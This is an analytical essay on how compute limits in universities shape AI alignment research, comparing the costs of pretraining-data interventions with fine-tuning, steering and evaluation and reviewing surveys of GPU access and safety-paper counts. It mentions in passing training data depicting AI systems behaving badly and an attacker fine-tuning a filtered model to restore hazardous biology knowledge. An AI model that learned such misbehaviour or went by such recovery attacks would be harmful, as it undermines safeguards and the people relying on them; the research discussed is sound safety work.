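# How academic compute limits push alignment research toward post-training methods

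## The training stages of a language model and the claim about compute

Alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave as people intend. Much of it concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers build these models in stages. In the first and most expensive stage, the model learns from a vast collection of text, much of it from the public internet. Later stages turn the result into a usable assistant, usually at a small fraction of the cost. Once a developer has released a finished model, anyone with a few good processors can retrain it slightly, alter how it runs, or test it, but building a comparable model from scratch takes far more computing power.

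That price difference may explain why academics mostly study how to correct or test finished models instead of experimenting with the data they are first trained on. Judging this explanation requires some knowledge of how language models are trained.

### From raw text to assistant

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a stretch of text. The training program then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens or more.

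Olmo 3, a model family from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the data, code and intermediate versions from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, computer code and other text. Midtraining followed, on 100 billion tokens with a heavier share of mathematics, code and question answering. The developers then trained the model to handle long documents, using a further 50 billion tokens for the smaller version (7 billion parameters) and 100 billion for the larger (32 billion). The result is the base model, which continues text plausibly but is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions like it.

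*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with less data than pretraining and more than post-training. *OctoThinker* (2025) also places it between the two in both tokens and computation. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, include the extension to long documents, which the Olmo developers count separately. Some researchers call the stage "annealing". All of these descriptions include a shorter, late part of base-model training on selected, higher-quality data, often with a new schedule for the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. Continued pretraining comes later, when a researcher trains a finished base model on a comparatively small amount of new text with the same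 next-token objective.

Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. Preference training uses pairs of answers and makes the model more likely to produce the better answer in each pair; direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can train several different models from one base model. The Olmo team used theirs to make one model that writes out its reasoning before answering and another that answers directly. They also released a variant made by applying reinforcement learning straight to the base model.

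An open-weight model is a model whose parameters anyone can download, though its developer may still keep the training data secret. Researchers can fine-tune the model without that data, but they will have difficulty finding out what it learned from.

### Where safety work enters

A data-level intervention changes what a model reads in pretraining or midtraining to make it safer. The simplest kind is filtering. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) aimed to train a model that knew little about biology that could be used in weapons. Their program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, mostly names of viruses, molecules and laboratory techniques. The strict version of the filter removed every flagged document. A milder version used a small classifier to recheck the flagged midtraining documents and restore the harmless ones.

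Developers can also rewrite text instead of deleting it. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the pipeline behind SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The pipeline rephrased moderately unsafe web pages as safer text with more context and turned the worst pages into educational articles and refusal dialogues. Developers can add text as well. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) generated millions of documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations and mixed them into the training data at about 1 per cent of the total. The AI system behaves well in some documents and badly in others, so the team could test whether a model learns its behaviour from descriptions of AI systems in its training data.

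Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a small, purpose-made dataset, which changes its weights. Researchers use it for safety to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, to train it on human preferences, and for "unlearning", which tries to suppress a piece of knowledge the model has already acquired. Steering changes a model's activations, the long list of numbers each layer passes to the next as the model runs, without changing its weights. A researcher first finds a direction in the activations that corresponds to some trait, for instance by comparing the activations for honest and dishonest statements. Adding that direction to the activations while the model writes pushes its behaviour toward the trait, and subtracting it pushes the behaviour away.

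Evaluation measures what a model does or can do. Its methods range from fixed sets of questions to red-teaming, in which testers search for inputs that make the model misbehave. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev with more than 100 contributors, classifies both red-teaming and interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, as verification. Red-teaming and interpretability require a model to examine, but it can be one that someone else built.

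The term "post-training methods" covers fine-tuning, steering, evaluation and every other kind of safety work that begins with an existing model. It is broader than what developers mean by "post-training", because it includes testing a model without training it.

### What each experiment has to train

Testing whether a filter on the training text makes models safer requires at least two models that differ only in their data. If a researcher trains just one model, on filtered text, nobody knows how it would have behaved without the filter. A model downloaded from the internet is a poor substitute for the second one, because it will also differ in size, architecture, amount of training text and many other details of its training, any of which could explain a difference in behaviour.

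Filtering shrinks the dataset, so a filtered model would otherwise train on less text and might be worse at everything. To keep the comparison equal, O'Brien and colleagues repeated part of the remaining text for their filtered models until every model had trained on 550 billion tokens. Tice and colleagues compared four base models of 6.9 billion parameters each: one with ordinary data, one with most discussion of AI removed, one with added stories of misbehaving AI and one with added stories of well-behaved AI. All four then went through identical fine-tuning and preference training. Studying when to introduce safety data requires more models still, because each starting point produces another one. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compares safety data introduced at different points of a 600-billion-token run.

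Researchers can save a little compute by reusing a model that others have released. For their ordinary model, Tice and colleagues reused a pretrained model released by O'Brien and colleagues and changed only the midtraining. A reused control works only if its makers also published their data and settings, and the altered model still needs its own training run. Ideally, each condition would have several runs, because even two models trained on the same data from different random starting values will differ slightly. Tice and colleagues lacked the compute for these repeats.

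A fine-tuning experiment also needs a comparison, but the downloaded model supplies it. The researcher copies the model, trains the copy, and compares the two. Someone else has already paid for all the earlier training. *Represented but misread* (2026) makes this kind of comparison without any training of its own, using six open-weight base models from four developers and their post-trained versions. Even a question about pretraining can sometimes be studied with downloaded models. Shang and colleagues wanted to know whether the safety that a model acquires in pretraining can pass to models that lack it. They downloaded SafeLM and used it as a teacher for other existing models, without pretraining anything themselves.

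### Counting computation

A project's compute is the amount of computation it uses. Researchers measure total compute in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. ("FLOPS", with a capital S, usually means operations per second.) They more often state budgets in GPU-hours. A GPU, or graphics processor, is the type of chip that does most AI training, and a GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour. A figure in GPU-hours is of little use without the name of the chip, because a new chip can be many times faster than an old one.

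A short formula gives the approximate cost of a training run:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Training a language model takes about 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens the model reads. This rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). For each token, the forward pass uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2*N* operations. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, or 4*N*, bringing the total to about 6*N* per token. Testing or steering a model requires only the forward pass, so it takes about 2*N* operations for each token the model reads or writes.

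Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. On the Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, O'Brien and colleagues measured an average of 558 trillion operations per second, a little over half the maker's theoretical maximum. At that speed the run takes about 60 H100-hours. Fine-tuning the same model on 20 million tokens takes 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or less than four minutes on one H100. The model is the same size in both cases, so the thousandfold difference comes entirely from the number of tokens. A filtering experiment that trains two such models would double the larger figure, while the fine-tuning experiment needs no extra training for its control.

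The rule is approximate. It leaves out the computation that grows with the length of the text the model processes at once, which Kaplan and colleagues judged small for the models they studied. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these *N* should count only the active ones, as *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, does in its table of training compute. Crashed runs and trial settings add to the total. Reinforcement learning can also require a lot of compute, because the model must generate many long answers before it can learn from them. The formula is good enough for rough comparisons, and safety researchers use it that way. For example, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) expresses the compute used to attack a model as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain it.

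### The claim in six premises

The gap in computing resources between industrial and academic research groups is called the compute divide. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson et al., 2024) argues that academics in machine learning as a whole respond to this gap by moving to topics that need less computation and to pretrained models that industry has released. The same argument can be applied to alignment research.

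1. Academic hardware covers post-training experiments but few pretraining experiments.
2. Academic safety papers concentrate on post-training methods.
3. The scarcity of compute causes this concentration.
4. Data-level work can achieve things that post-training work cannot.
5. Cheap proxy experiments do not close the gap.
6. More public compute would change what academics study.

The first premise depends largely on what counts as a pretraining experiment. It concerns models large enough to show the behaviour that safety researchers worry about, not the tiny models a student can pretrain on a single chip in an afternoon. For some behaviours, the required size is large. Tice and colleagues note that their 6.9-billion-parameter models cannot handle the long tasks with tools that a realistic test would involve. The second premise can be checked by counting papers, though the count will depend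 on how one classifies borderline cases.

It is harder to establish that limited compute causes academics to favour post-training methods. They could be short of compute and favour these methods for other reasons. Fine-tuning gives results within hours or days and resembles what companies do to the models they sell, so a researcher with unlimited hardware might choose it too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists three drawbacks of experiments on pretraining data: they can be expensive, they are prone to error, and they produce results slowly. More hardware removes the problem of expense and shortens the wait for results, but does little to prevent errors.

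The argument's fourth premise is that fine-tuning cannot do everything that better training data can. If it could, academics would lose nothing by leaving pretraining to others. O'Brien and colleagues think the premise is true, and suggest that researchers have struggled to build safeguards that survive later tampering partly because of "a past focus on post-training techniques".

A proxy experiment uses a smaller model or a shorter intervention to predict the result of an expensive one. For example, researchers can add documents during continued pretraining instead of doing a full run. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) also changed the subject matter. They trained small models on records of chess games because varying both pretraining and reinforcement learning in large language models would have cost too much. Where such substitutes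 predict the behaviour of full-sized models, the cost of a full run is no longer an obstacle, and the fifth premise is false.

The sixth premise is a forecast about policy, and it could be wrong even if the other five are right. A public computing centre might divide its machines into shares too small for pretraining, or allocate the machines to other fields.

The argument can mean that compute is the main reason academic safety research looks as it does, or only that it is one reason among several. Besiroglu and colleagues give four reasons why academic groups use less hardware than industrial ones: less funding, fewer engineers who can run large clusters, poorer access to data centres, and a wider range of interests, many of which do not require large machines. Money can buy processors and rent space in a data centre, but training cluster engineers takes longer, and funding does not give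 researchers new interests. If compute is the main reason, a large grant of computing time should by itself draw academics toward data-level work. If it is only one of several, academics might use the same grant mainly for bigger fine-tuning experiments.

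## What academic hardware can run and what each kind of safety experiment costs

The most detailed figures on academic hardware come from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), a study by computer scientists at Brown University. For three weeks in April 2024, they circulated a questionnaire by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels. Fifty researchers from 35 institutions replied, about 60 per cent of them doctoral students. The questions covered the number and type of GPUs each person or project could use, and for how long, because a month with four GPUs allows very different experiments from an afternoon with them.

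A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped researchers could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. The most common chips were the RTX 3090, a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory that cost about $1,300 at the time; the A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes ($4,800); and the A100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes ($19,000). Only 10 per cent had access to the faster H100, which cost $30,000. Conditions varied widely. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only four RTX 3090s in a desktop computer, while a Swiss respondent was looking forward to a national system with some 10,000 H100s.

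Most respondents (85 per cent) had no cloud budget for renting extra machines. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that a machine with eight A100s costs less than $200,000 to own, against about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. But researchers who rely on a university's own machines are limited to what it has, and 41 per cent of respondents could not spread one job over several machines. Their largest experiments had to fit on a single machine, which usually has at most eight GPUs. Some respondents also waited two or three days for GPUs to come free, and longer before conference deadlines.

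Between 70 and 80 per cent of respondents used their GPUs for fine-tuning, for running existing models or for training small ones, and 57 per cent used them for analysing models. 17 per cent reported pretraining experiments on models with less than 1 billion parameters. Two-thirds rated their access to GPUs at three or lower out of five, which Khandelwal and colleagues took as a sign that most would run more expensive experiments if they could. But a three meant that respondents could run many, though not all, of the experiments they wanted, so some of them were only mildly constrained.

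Fifty volunteers are a small sample, and people frustrated with their hardware may have been more likely to reply. Other surveys give similar numbers, though. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports a July 2021 survey of 312 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), about a quarter of them from industry. Of the 229 who said how many GPUs they had, 62 per cent had fewer than eight. In the previous year, 57.4 per cent of all respondents had been unable to run an experiment that was important to one of their projects.

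Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, later asked 229 first authors what computing resources they had used for papers on large pretrained models. They again typically used one to eight GPUs, most commonly one to four, and the median project lasted 123 days. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) similarly found that only 11.7 per cent of the 2025 NLP papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more.

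These figures are ageing, but in November 2026 *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still relied on the 2024 survey to describe academics' access to GPUs. Academic chips have certainly become faster since that survey, but probably not everywhere. Allen and Taufer report that research spending at the 90th percentile of American doctoral computing departments rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the most recent year, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles hardly changed. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) describes campus clusters with hundreds or thousands of computers at the leading American universities, but researchers and students from every discipline share them.

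Two of the older surveys cast doubt on a large compute gap between academia and industry. Lee and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in GPU access between any two job sectors. But 15 respondents, each with more than 100 GPUs, had 86 per cent of the total. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed more than 500 American AI researchers in 2022, found that academics and industry researchers had used similar numbers of GPU-hours on their most demanding recent project.

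Both surveys predate ChatGPT. Counting GPU-hours also equates an hour on an RTX 3090, a gaming card, with an hour on an H100, a data-centre chip that is about ten times as fast by the manufacturer's figures. Gelles and colleagues acknowledged this problem but thought GPU-hours a better measure than money, because researchers who use a university's own machines often pay nothing and cannot say what their computing cost. In any case, the first premise depends on whether academics have enough compute for pretraining experiments, not on how much companies have.

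### Pretraining on a few GPUs

Khandelwal and colleagues then measured what academic hardware can train. Their main examples were the Pythia models, which the non-profit research group EleutherAI trained on about 300 billion tokens each and released with full training details. For each model and set of GPUs, they timed a few training steps and multiplied by the number of steps in the original run, rather than completing the run themselves. A real run would probably take somewhat longer.

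Memory is the first obstacle. During training, the GPUs must hold the model's parameters, gradients, optimizer states and activations. Khandelwal and colleagues found that Pythia-6.9B, the largest model they tested, needed more memory than any single GPU in their study had. Software can work around this limit, with some loss of speed, by dividing the data in memory among several GPUs, moving part of it to the computer's main memory, or discarding activations and recomputing them for the backward pass. The researchers tried up to 22 combinations of these techniques and others that only speed up training, and kept the fastest. For Pythia-1B on four A100s, the best settings cut training time from 41 days to 18.

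The table shows their estimates in days.

| Model | Four RTX 3090s | Four A6000s | Four A100s | Four H100s | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Pythia-410M | 35 | 26 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Pythia-1B | 77 | 40 | 18 | 8 | 4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 485 | 150 | 71 | 31 | 15 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,769 | 819 | 170 | 69 | 32 |

A researcher who can use four A100s for a few weeks can pretrain a model with 1 billion parameters. Training the 6.9-billion-parameter model on the same GPUs would take more than five months. It would take 69 days on four H100s and still a month on eight, the best hardware that the study counted as academic.

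Khandelwal and colleagues saw these results as encouraging, since many academics assume that they cannot pretrain anything. The hardware cost of a single run supports that optimism. A machine with four H100s cost about $130,000 in 2024. Spread over five years of constant use, that comes to about $600 for a Pythia-1B run and $4,900 for a Pythia-6.9B run, excluding electricity and staff. Getting the machine for long enough is harder. The larger run would take about ten weeks, and few groups could give one student all four H100s for that long while everyone else waited.

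### From a full run to a steering vector

Two safety teams have published the cost of pretraining experiments at about this scale. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained for their study of data filtering have the same architecture as Pythia-6.9B, with 6.86 billion parameters by their count, and read 550 billion tokens. Instead of the usual six operations per parameter per token, O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.32, mainly because they saved memory by recomputing intermediate results. One run therefore takes

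8.32 × (6.86 × 10⁹) × (5.50 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.14 × 10²² FLOP.

At the measured speed of their H100s, the run needs 15,632 GPU-hours. It took about five days on their cluster of 128 H100s. On four H100s it would take 163 days, longer than the median project in the survey by Hao and colleagues took from start to finish. As a rough check, scaling the estimate by Khandelwal and colleagues for the same architecture from 300 to 550 billion tokens gives about 127 days on four H100s, which is still more than four months.

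The same arithmetic gives the compute needed for less demanding experiments on the same model. The next table uses 8.32 operations per parameter per token for training and two for running the model without training it.

| Experiment | Tokens | H100-hours | Time on four H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and midtraining | 550 billion | 15,632 | 163 days |
| Midtraining only | 50 billion | 1,420 | 15 days |
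| Supervised fine-tuning into an assistant | 4 billion | 114 | 28 hours |
| Continued pretraining | 1 billion | 28 | 7 hours |
| Fine-tuning on a narrow topic | 300 million | 8.5 | 2 hours |
| Multiple-choice evaluation | 10 million | 0.07 | 1 minute |
| Finding a steering direction | 400,000 | 0.003 | 3 seconds |

The token counts for training come from experiments by O'Brien and colleagues and by Tice and colleagues. Midtraining doesn't fit the first premise well, because it allows data-level interventions, yet a researcher who starts from someone else's pretrained checkpoint needs only about two weeks on four H100s for each version. The better-equipped academics in the 2024 survey could train at least one or two versions this way. Nearly everyone with a few data-centre GPUs could do continued pretraining.

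These figures are optimistic for the smaller jobs. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 305 million tokens of biology papers to test whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge. This took about 17 hours on two H200s, which do arithmetic as fast as the H100 and have more memory. The run therefore used 34 GPU-hours, which is four times what the formula predicts but still only a night's work for four GPUs. Part of the difference is probably due to the small batches of 16 passages, which GPUs process less efficiently than the huge batches used in pretraining.

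Turning a base model into an assistant takes little additional compute. Tice and colleagues trained each of their models with supervised fine-tuning on about 4 billion tokens, then with direct preference optimization, which took five hours on six B200s, a newer and faster chip. Together the two stages took roughly 150 GPU-hours, with the first estimated by formula. That is less than 1 per cent of the roughly 20,000 GPU-hours they estimate it took to produce one complete model from scratch.

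Evaluation and steering take even less compute. Tice and colleagues tested each model on 4,174 questions about how an AI system should act in a difficult situation. They asked each question in eight formats, combining four wordings with both orders of the answers, for a total of 33,392 prompts per model. At 300 tokens per prompt, an H100 would process them all in about four minutes at full speed, or in less than an hour at a tenth of that speed.

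To find a steering direction in a 7-billion-parameter model, a researcher might run the model on 1,000 pairs of contrasting statements, each 200 tokens long, and record the activations. This takes about ten seconds on one H100. Steering then requires only a few extra additions at each step of running the model. At two bytes per parameter, the model occupies 14 gigabytes and fits on a $1,300 gaming card. The professor with four RTX 3090s in a desktop could do this work, but would need nearly five years to pretrain Pythia-6.9B.

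### Conditions, repeats and failed runs

Pretraining experiments usually need more than one run. Tice and colleagues assumed a price of $1.75 per GPU-hour, which puts the cost of each of their models at about $35,000. Because they reused a checkpoint for the ordinary model, they had to train only three models from scratch for their main comparison, at a total cost of about $105,000.

Repeating the experiment would have cost several times as much. Training all four versions from three different random starting points would take 12 runs and about 240,000 GPU-hours, or $420,000 at the same price. On four GPUs of the same kind, it would take nearly seven years. Tice and colleagues could not afford such repeats, so they tested each model with several prompt wordings instead. This measures how much a model's answers depend on the phrasing of the question, but not whether a second model trained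 on the same data would behave the same way.

A fine-tuning study with the same design runs easily on academic hardware. Twelve runs at 34 GPU-hours each take 408 GPU-hours, or a little over four days on four GPUs. Twelve midtraining runs take about 17,000 GPU-hours, slightly more than one full pretraining run. Academic hardware can therefore handle a simple midtraining comparison, but not one with several conditions and repeats.

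The price of one run is a poor guide to a project's budget, because total spending also includes trial runs and versions that never appear in the main results. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a contract worth $476,000, which would buy about 17 full-length runs at $1.75 per GPU-hour. They may well have paid a higher rate, so this is not an estimate of how many runs they did.

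Preparing the data also takes hardware time, most of which doesn't show up in a FLOP count. The filtering pipeline added less than 1 per cent to the arithmetic of one training run, yet it took about a day and a half on a cluster with 80 H100s. That is some 2,900 GPU-hours, or nearly a fifth of the GPU time for a training run. Much of the work was searching documents for listed terms, which runs on ordinary processors and adds almost nothing to a count of GPU operations. But a team has to filter its data only once, and can then train any number of models on the result.

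### Expensive post-training research

Some post-training research takes more compute than a steering experiment. Suppose a researcher uses reinforcement learning to train the same 6.9-billion-parameter model on 100,000 problems, sampling 16 answers of 5,000 tokens for each. The model then generates and trains on 8 billion tokens. At two operations per parameter to generate each token and six to train on it, the run takes about 220 H100-hours at full speed.

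In practice, a model writes much more slowly than it reads, because it generates one token at a time and the GPU spends much of that time fetching parameters from memory instead of calculating. If writing ran at a tenth of full speed, the total would rise to about 710 GPU-hours, or more than a week on four H100s. That is half the GPU-hours of a midtraining run, for a single version of the model. Tice and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of their post-training, partly to keep it simple and partly because they prioritized pretraining when allocating compute.

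Tests of AI agents, which use software tools to work through long tasks, can also involve a lot of text. Running 500 tasks ten times each, at 100,000 tokens per attempt, uses 500 million tokens. An open-weight model with 70 billion parameters would need about 35 H100-hours to process them at full speed, and perhaps ten times as many in practice. For models available only through a company's paid service, the obstacle is the price of using the service, and having a university cluster doesn't reduce it.

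Evaluation research, like pretraining research, needs a lot of compute when it tests many conditions. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trained small predictors, called probes, to estimate how unfairly a model treats different groups. The experiment combined four sample sizes, five limits on probe size and eight random seeds, then repeated every combination with eight further seeds. The resulting 1,280 tasks, each covering five levels of access to the model, used about 1,930 GPU-hours on workstation cards. That is more than the midtraining run in the table, although on slower chips. Nearly all the GPU time went on the auditing. The models under audit were so small that ordinary processors could train all 13,200 of them in 754 processor-hours.

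The costs of the two kinds of research therefore overlap. An academic who can afford a serious reinforcement learning project could usually afford to compare two midtraining mixtures instead, so hardware alone does not explain a preference for reinforcement learning. The smallest useful projects still differ in size. A student can do a respectable steering or evaluation study on a 7-billion-parameter model in an afternoon of GPU time, while any pretraining experiment on a model of that size takes far more.

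### The price of small models

Pretraining experiments quickly become affordable as models get smaller. EleutherAI originally trained Pythia-1B on 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. With the better software that Khandelwal and colleagues tested, the same run takes 72 GPU-days on A100s or 32 on H100s. At $1.75 per GPU-hour, renting the H100s would cost about $1,300.

Many experiments need fewer than 300 billion training tokens. If 20 billion are enough, training a 1-billion-parameter model at the measured speeds would take about 13 hours on four H100s or 29 hours on four A100s. A filtering experiment with two conditions and three random seeds requires six runs, which would take about a week on four A100s. Even four gaming cards could finish them in a month. Renting H100s for all six runs would cost about $540.

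Still smaller experiments cost very little. Follow-up experiments in August 2026 for *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) took about 45 hours on a single H100 for 81 training runs, or just over half an hour per run. At the same rental price, the whole set would cost less than $80. Earlier experiments for the paper included 218 runs that took about 100 hours in total on an Apple M4 Pro, a chip for personal computers.

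Pretraining research has become easier as well as cheaper. Tice and colleagues say that free software and datasets from EleutherAI, the Allen Institute for AI and others have greatly lowered the barrier to it. They did not have to write their own program for training across hundreds of GPUs or collect text from the web. A university group starting today can use the same tools, so it needs fewer specialist engineers than it would have a few years ago.

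But developers now train small models for much longer than they used to. Khandelwal and colleagues note that OLMo-1B, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, read ten times as many tokens as Pythia-1B. That run would take about 80 days on four H100s. Training a small model comparable to those developers release would therefore take an academic almost the same time as training Pythia-6.9B.

The first premise is therefore right about larger models but wrong about small ones. On four A100s, an academic can train 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens each for a properly repeated comparison, or train one such model on 300 billion tokens. A controlled pretraining experiment with 7 billion parameters and hundreds of billions of tokens is out of reach. O'Brien and colleagues chose that scale to test their filter, not to compete with commercial models. They trained until the model could answer half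 the questions on a four-option test of hazardous biology, where guessing would score a quarter, and kept the rest of their compute for the filtering experiments. A model trained on unfiltered text had to score above chance for them to see whether the filter removed anything.

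## Which methods safety papers study

Counting how many academic safety papers study each stage of training would test the second premise directly. The existing counts don't do this. Some compare academics with companies across all of machine learning, and others sort safety papers by topic, so any figure for academic safety research has to be calculated by combining them.

### Machine learning as a whole

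Besiroglu and colleagues looked for signs that academics lose ground in a topic as it needs more computation. They used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly publications, to collect about 1.2 million papers from 2012 to 2021 in the top 25 subfields of machine learning. They estimated how much computation each subfield used by counting certain words in its abstracts. They chose these words from frequent terms in papers presenting models trained with at least 10¹⁹ FLOP, picking those they expected to go with large-scale computing, such as "GPU", "billion" and "distributed computing".

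Where compute terms became 10 per cent more common, the share of papers written by academics alone fell by 1.73 per cent. The fall was steeper in natural language processing (2.43 per cent) and in language modelling (2.76 per cent). Over the whole period, use of these terms grew by 17.8 per cent in academic abstracts and by 33 per cent in industrial ones.

The word list is crude because it includes "size", "memory", "budget" and "expensive", which also turn up in papers about making models cheaper. Besiroglu and colleagues report broadly similar results with other reasonable lists. A harder problem is their use of the share of academic-only teams, which falls both when academics abandon a topic and when they stay but take on a co-author from a company.

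One study's evidence that academics have turned to industry's pretrained models is the growth in research on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers searched every paper from NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, between 2018 and 2022 for mentions of BERT and two of its variants. They counted papers that modified the model or tested how it reacted to altered input, but not those that only used it as a benchmark for something else. The number of BERT studies more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3 per cent of the conference's papers.

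The published BERT figures do not separate academic authors from industrial ones, so the growth could have come from either. Their count of large models is stronger evidence. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies built 16 on their own and academic institutions built one, so an academic who wanted to study a model that size would usually have had to use someone else's. But the data on research topics end in 2021, before ChatGPT, and none of the figures cover safety research separately.

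Hao and colleagues have newer data that does record the training stage. Alongside their survey of authors, they collected 34,828 papers accepted by eight machine learning and language conferences from 2022 to 2024. They searched titles and abstracts for keywords and found 5,889 papers on foundation models, which are large pretrained models that people adapt to many uses. They then used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to assign each paper to one stage based on its title and abstract, running it five times per paper and taking the majority vote. This put 48.7 per cent of the papers under inference (running a trained model), 36.1 per cent under post-training and 13.3 per cent under pretraining.

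These percentages depend on a very short prompt, which asked GPT-4o mini to choose between "pre-trained", "post-trained" and "inference" without explaining the terms. A paper that downloads a pre-trained model and analyses it could easily end up under "pre-trained", which would inflate the 13.3 per cent. When a paper covered several stages, only the first one mentioned counted. Elsewhere, Hao and colleagues define inference to include safety and "real-world alignment", so a study of safer pretraining data would fit two categories.

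Papers coded as pretraining reported significantly more GPUs than the others. This was the only significant difference in hardware, and academic and industrial papers reported similar numbers. But only about one paper in six reports how many GPUs it used, and the reported number is often too low. Hao and colleagues were able to check the number with the first author for 140 papers, and in 46 per cent of cases the author gave a higher one.

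Hao and colleagues report training stage and affiliation separately, so their figures don't show how many pretraining papers came from academia. They assign each paper to the senior author's institution, which gives 4,851 academic papers, 1,425 industrial ones and 239 from hospitals, independent researchers and others. These totals include more than 600 papers that one conference rejected or that their authors withdrew, and the percentages for training stages may include them too. If so, the sample has about 870 pretraining papers. Industry could have written all of them, or academics could have, in which case pretraining would make up 18 per cent of academic output.

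If the coding is roughly right, that upper limit still means that at least four-fifths of academic papers on foundation models concern what happens after pretraining. Hao and colleagues have promised to release the underlying data, which anyone could use to replace the limit with an actual figure.

### Safety papers at three conferences

The largest survey of AI safety papers at conferences appeared in July 2026. It covers every paper accepted since 2019 by the three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, except for NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used titles and abstracts to classify 2,328 of the 55,794 papers (4.2 per cent) as AI safety. The number of safety papers per year rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026. The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics.

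| Topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| Eleven smaller topics | 267 | 11% |

Adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs designed to cause errors, and scalable oversight is supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check. None of the 17 topics is a training stage, so a study like that of O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered biology out of pretraining data, might count as a safeguard, as alignment training or as "biorisk", a topic with only three papers.

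The topics still give some idea of the methods. Work on interpretability, red-teaming and safeguards, which makes up 49 per cent of the papers, usually starts from an existing model. Alignment training probably consists mostly of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the category could also include experiments on pretraining data. Adversarial robustness, the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, is harder to judge because researchers in that field often train small image classifiers from scratch, which takes far less compute than pretraining a language model.

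The classification may also exclude some data-level work from "safety" because it puts ethics and fairness in a separate class. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the two fields as largely parallel, with ethics covering present harms, social bias and flaws in how companies produce AI systems. Research on toxic or biased training text fits that description of ethics well. The 2,328 papers might therefore leave out a study on removing slurs from a pretraining corpus, but would include one on fine-tuning a model to refuse dangerous requests.

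The compilers also searched the full texts for links to any of a list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders. Of the roughly 2,300 papers they could retrieve, about 600 had such a link. Many of the rest presumably come from ordinary university groups, but the search did not look for universities as such. The count covers only papers accepted at the main conferences, so it leaves out workshop papers, company reports, unpublished preprints and everything from the specialist language conferences.

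### The Shallow Review of 2025

A second list covers much of this missing material. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts about 800 links to papers and blog posts, mostly from December 2024 to November 2025, into some 70 research agendas. Its compilers call it shallow because they are not specialists in most of the subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry. Unlike the conference count, the review has categories that refer to pretraining.

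| Research agenda | Outputs listed |
|---|---|
| Alignment at pretraining time | 2 |
| Data filtering | 4 |
| Stories about AI as training data | 4 |
| Data attribution | 12 |
| Activation engineering (steering) | 15 |
| Alignment after pretraining | 16 |
| Unlearning | 18 |
| Capability evaluations | 34 |
| Sparse coding (a form of interpretability) | 44 |
| Red-teaming | 57 |

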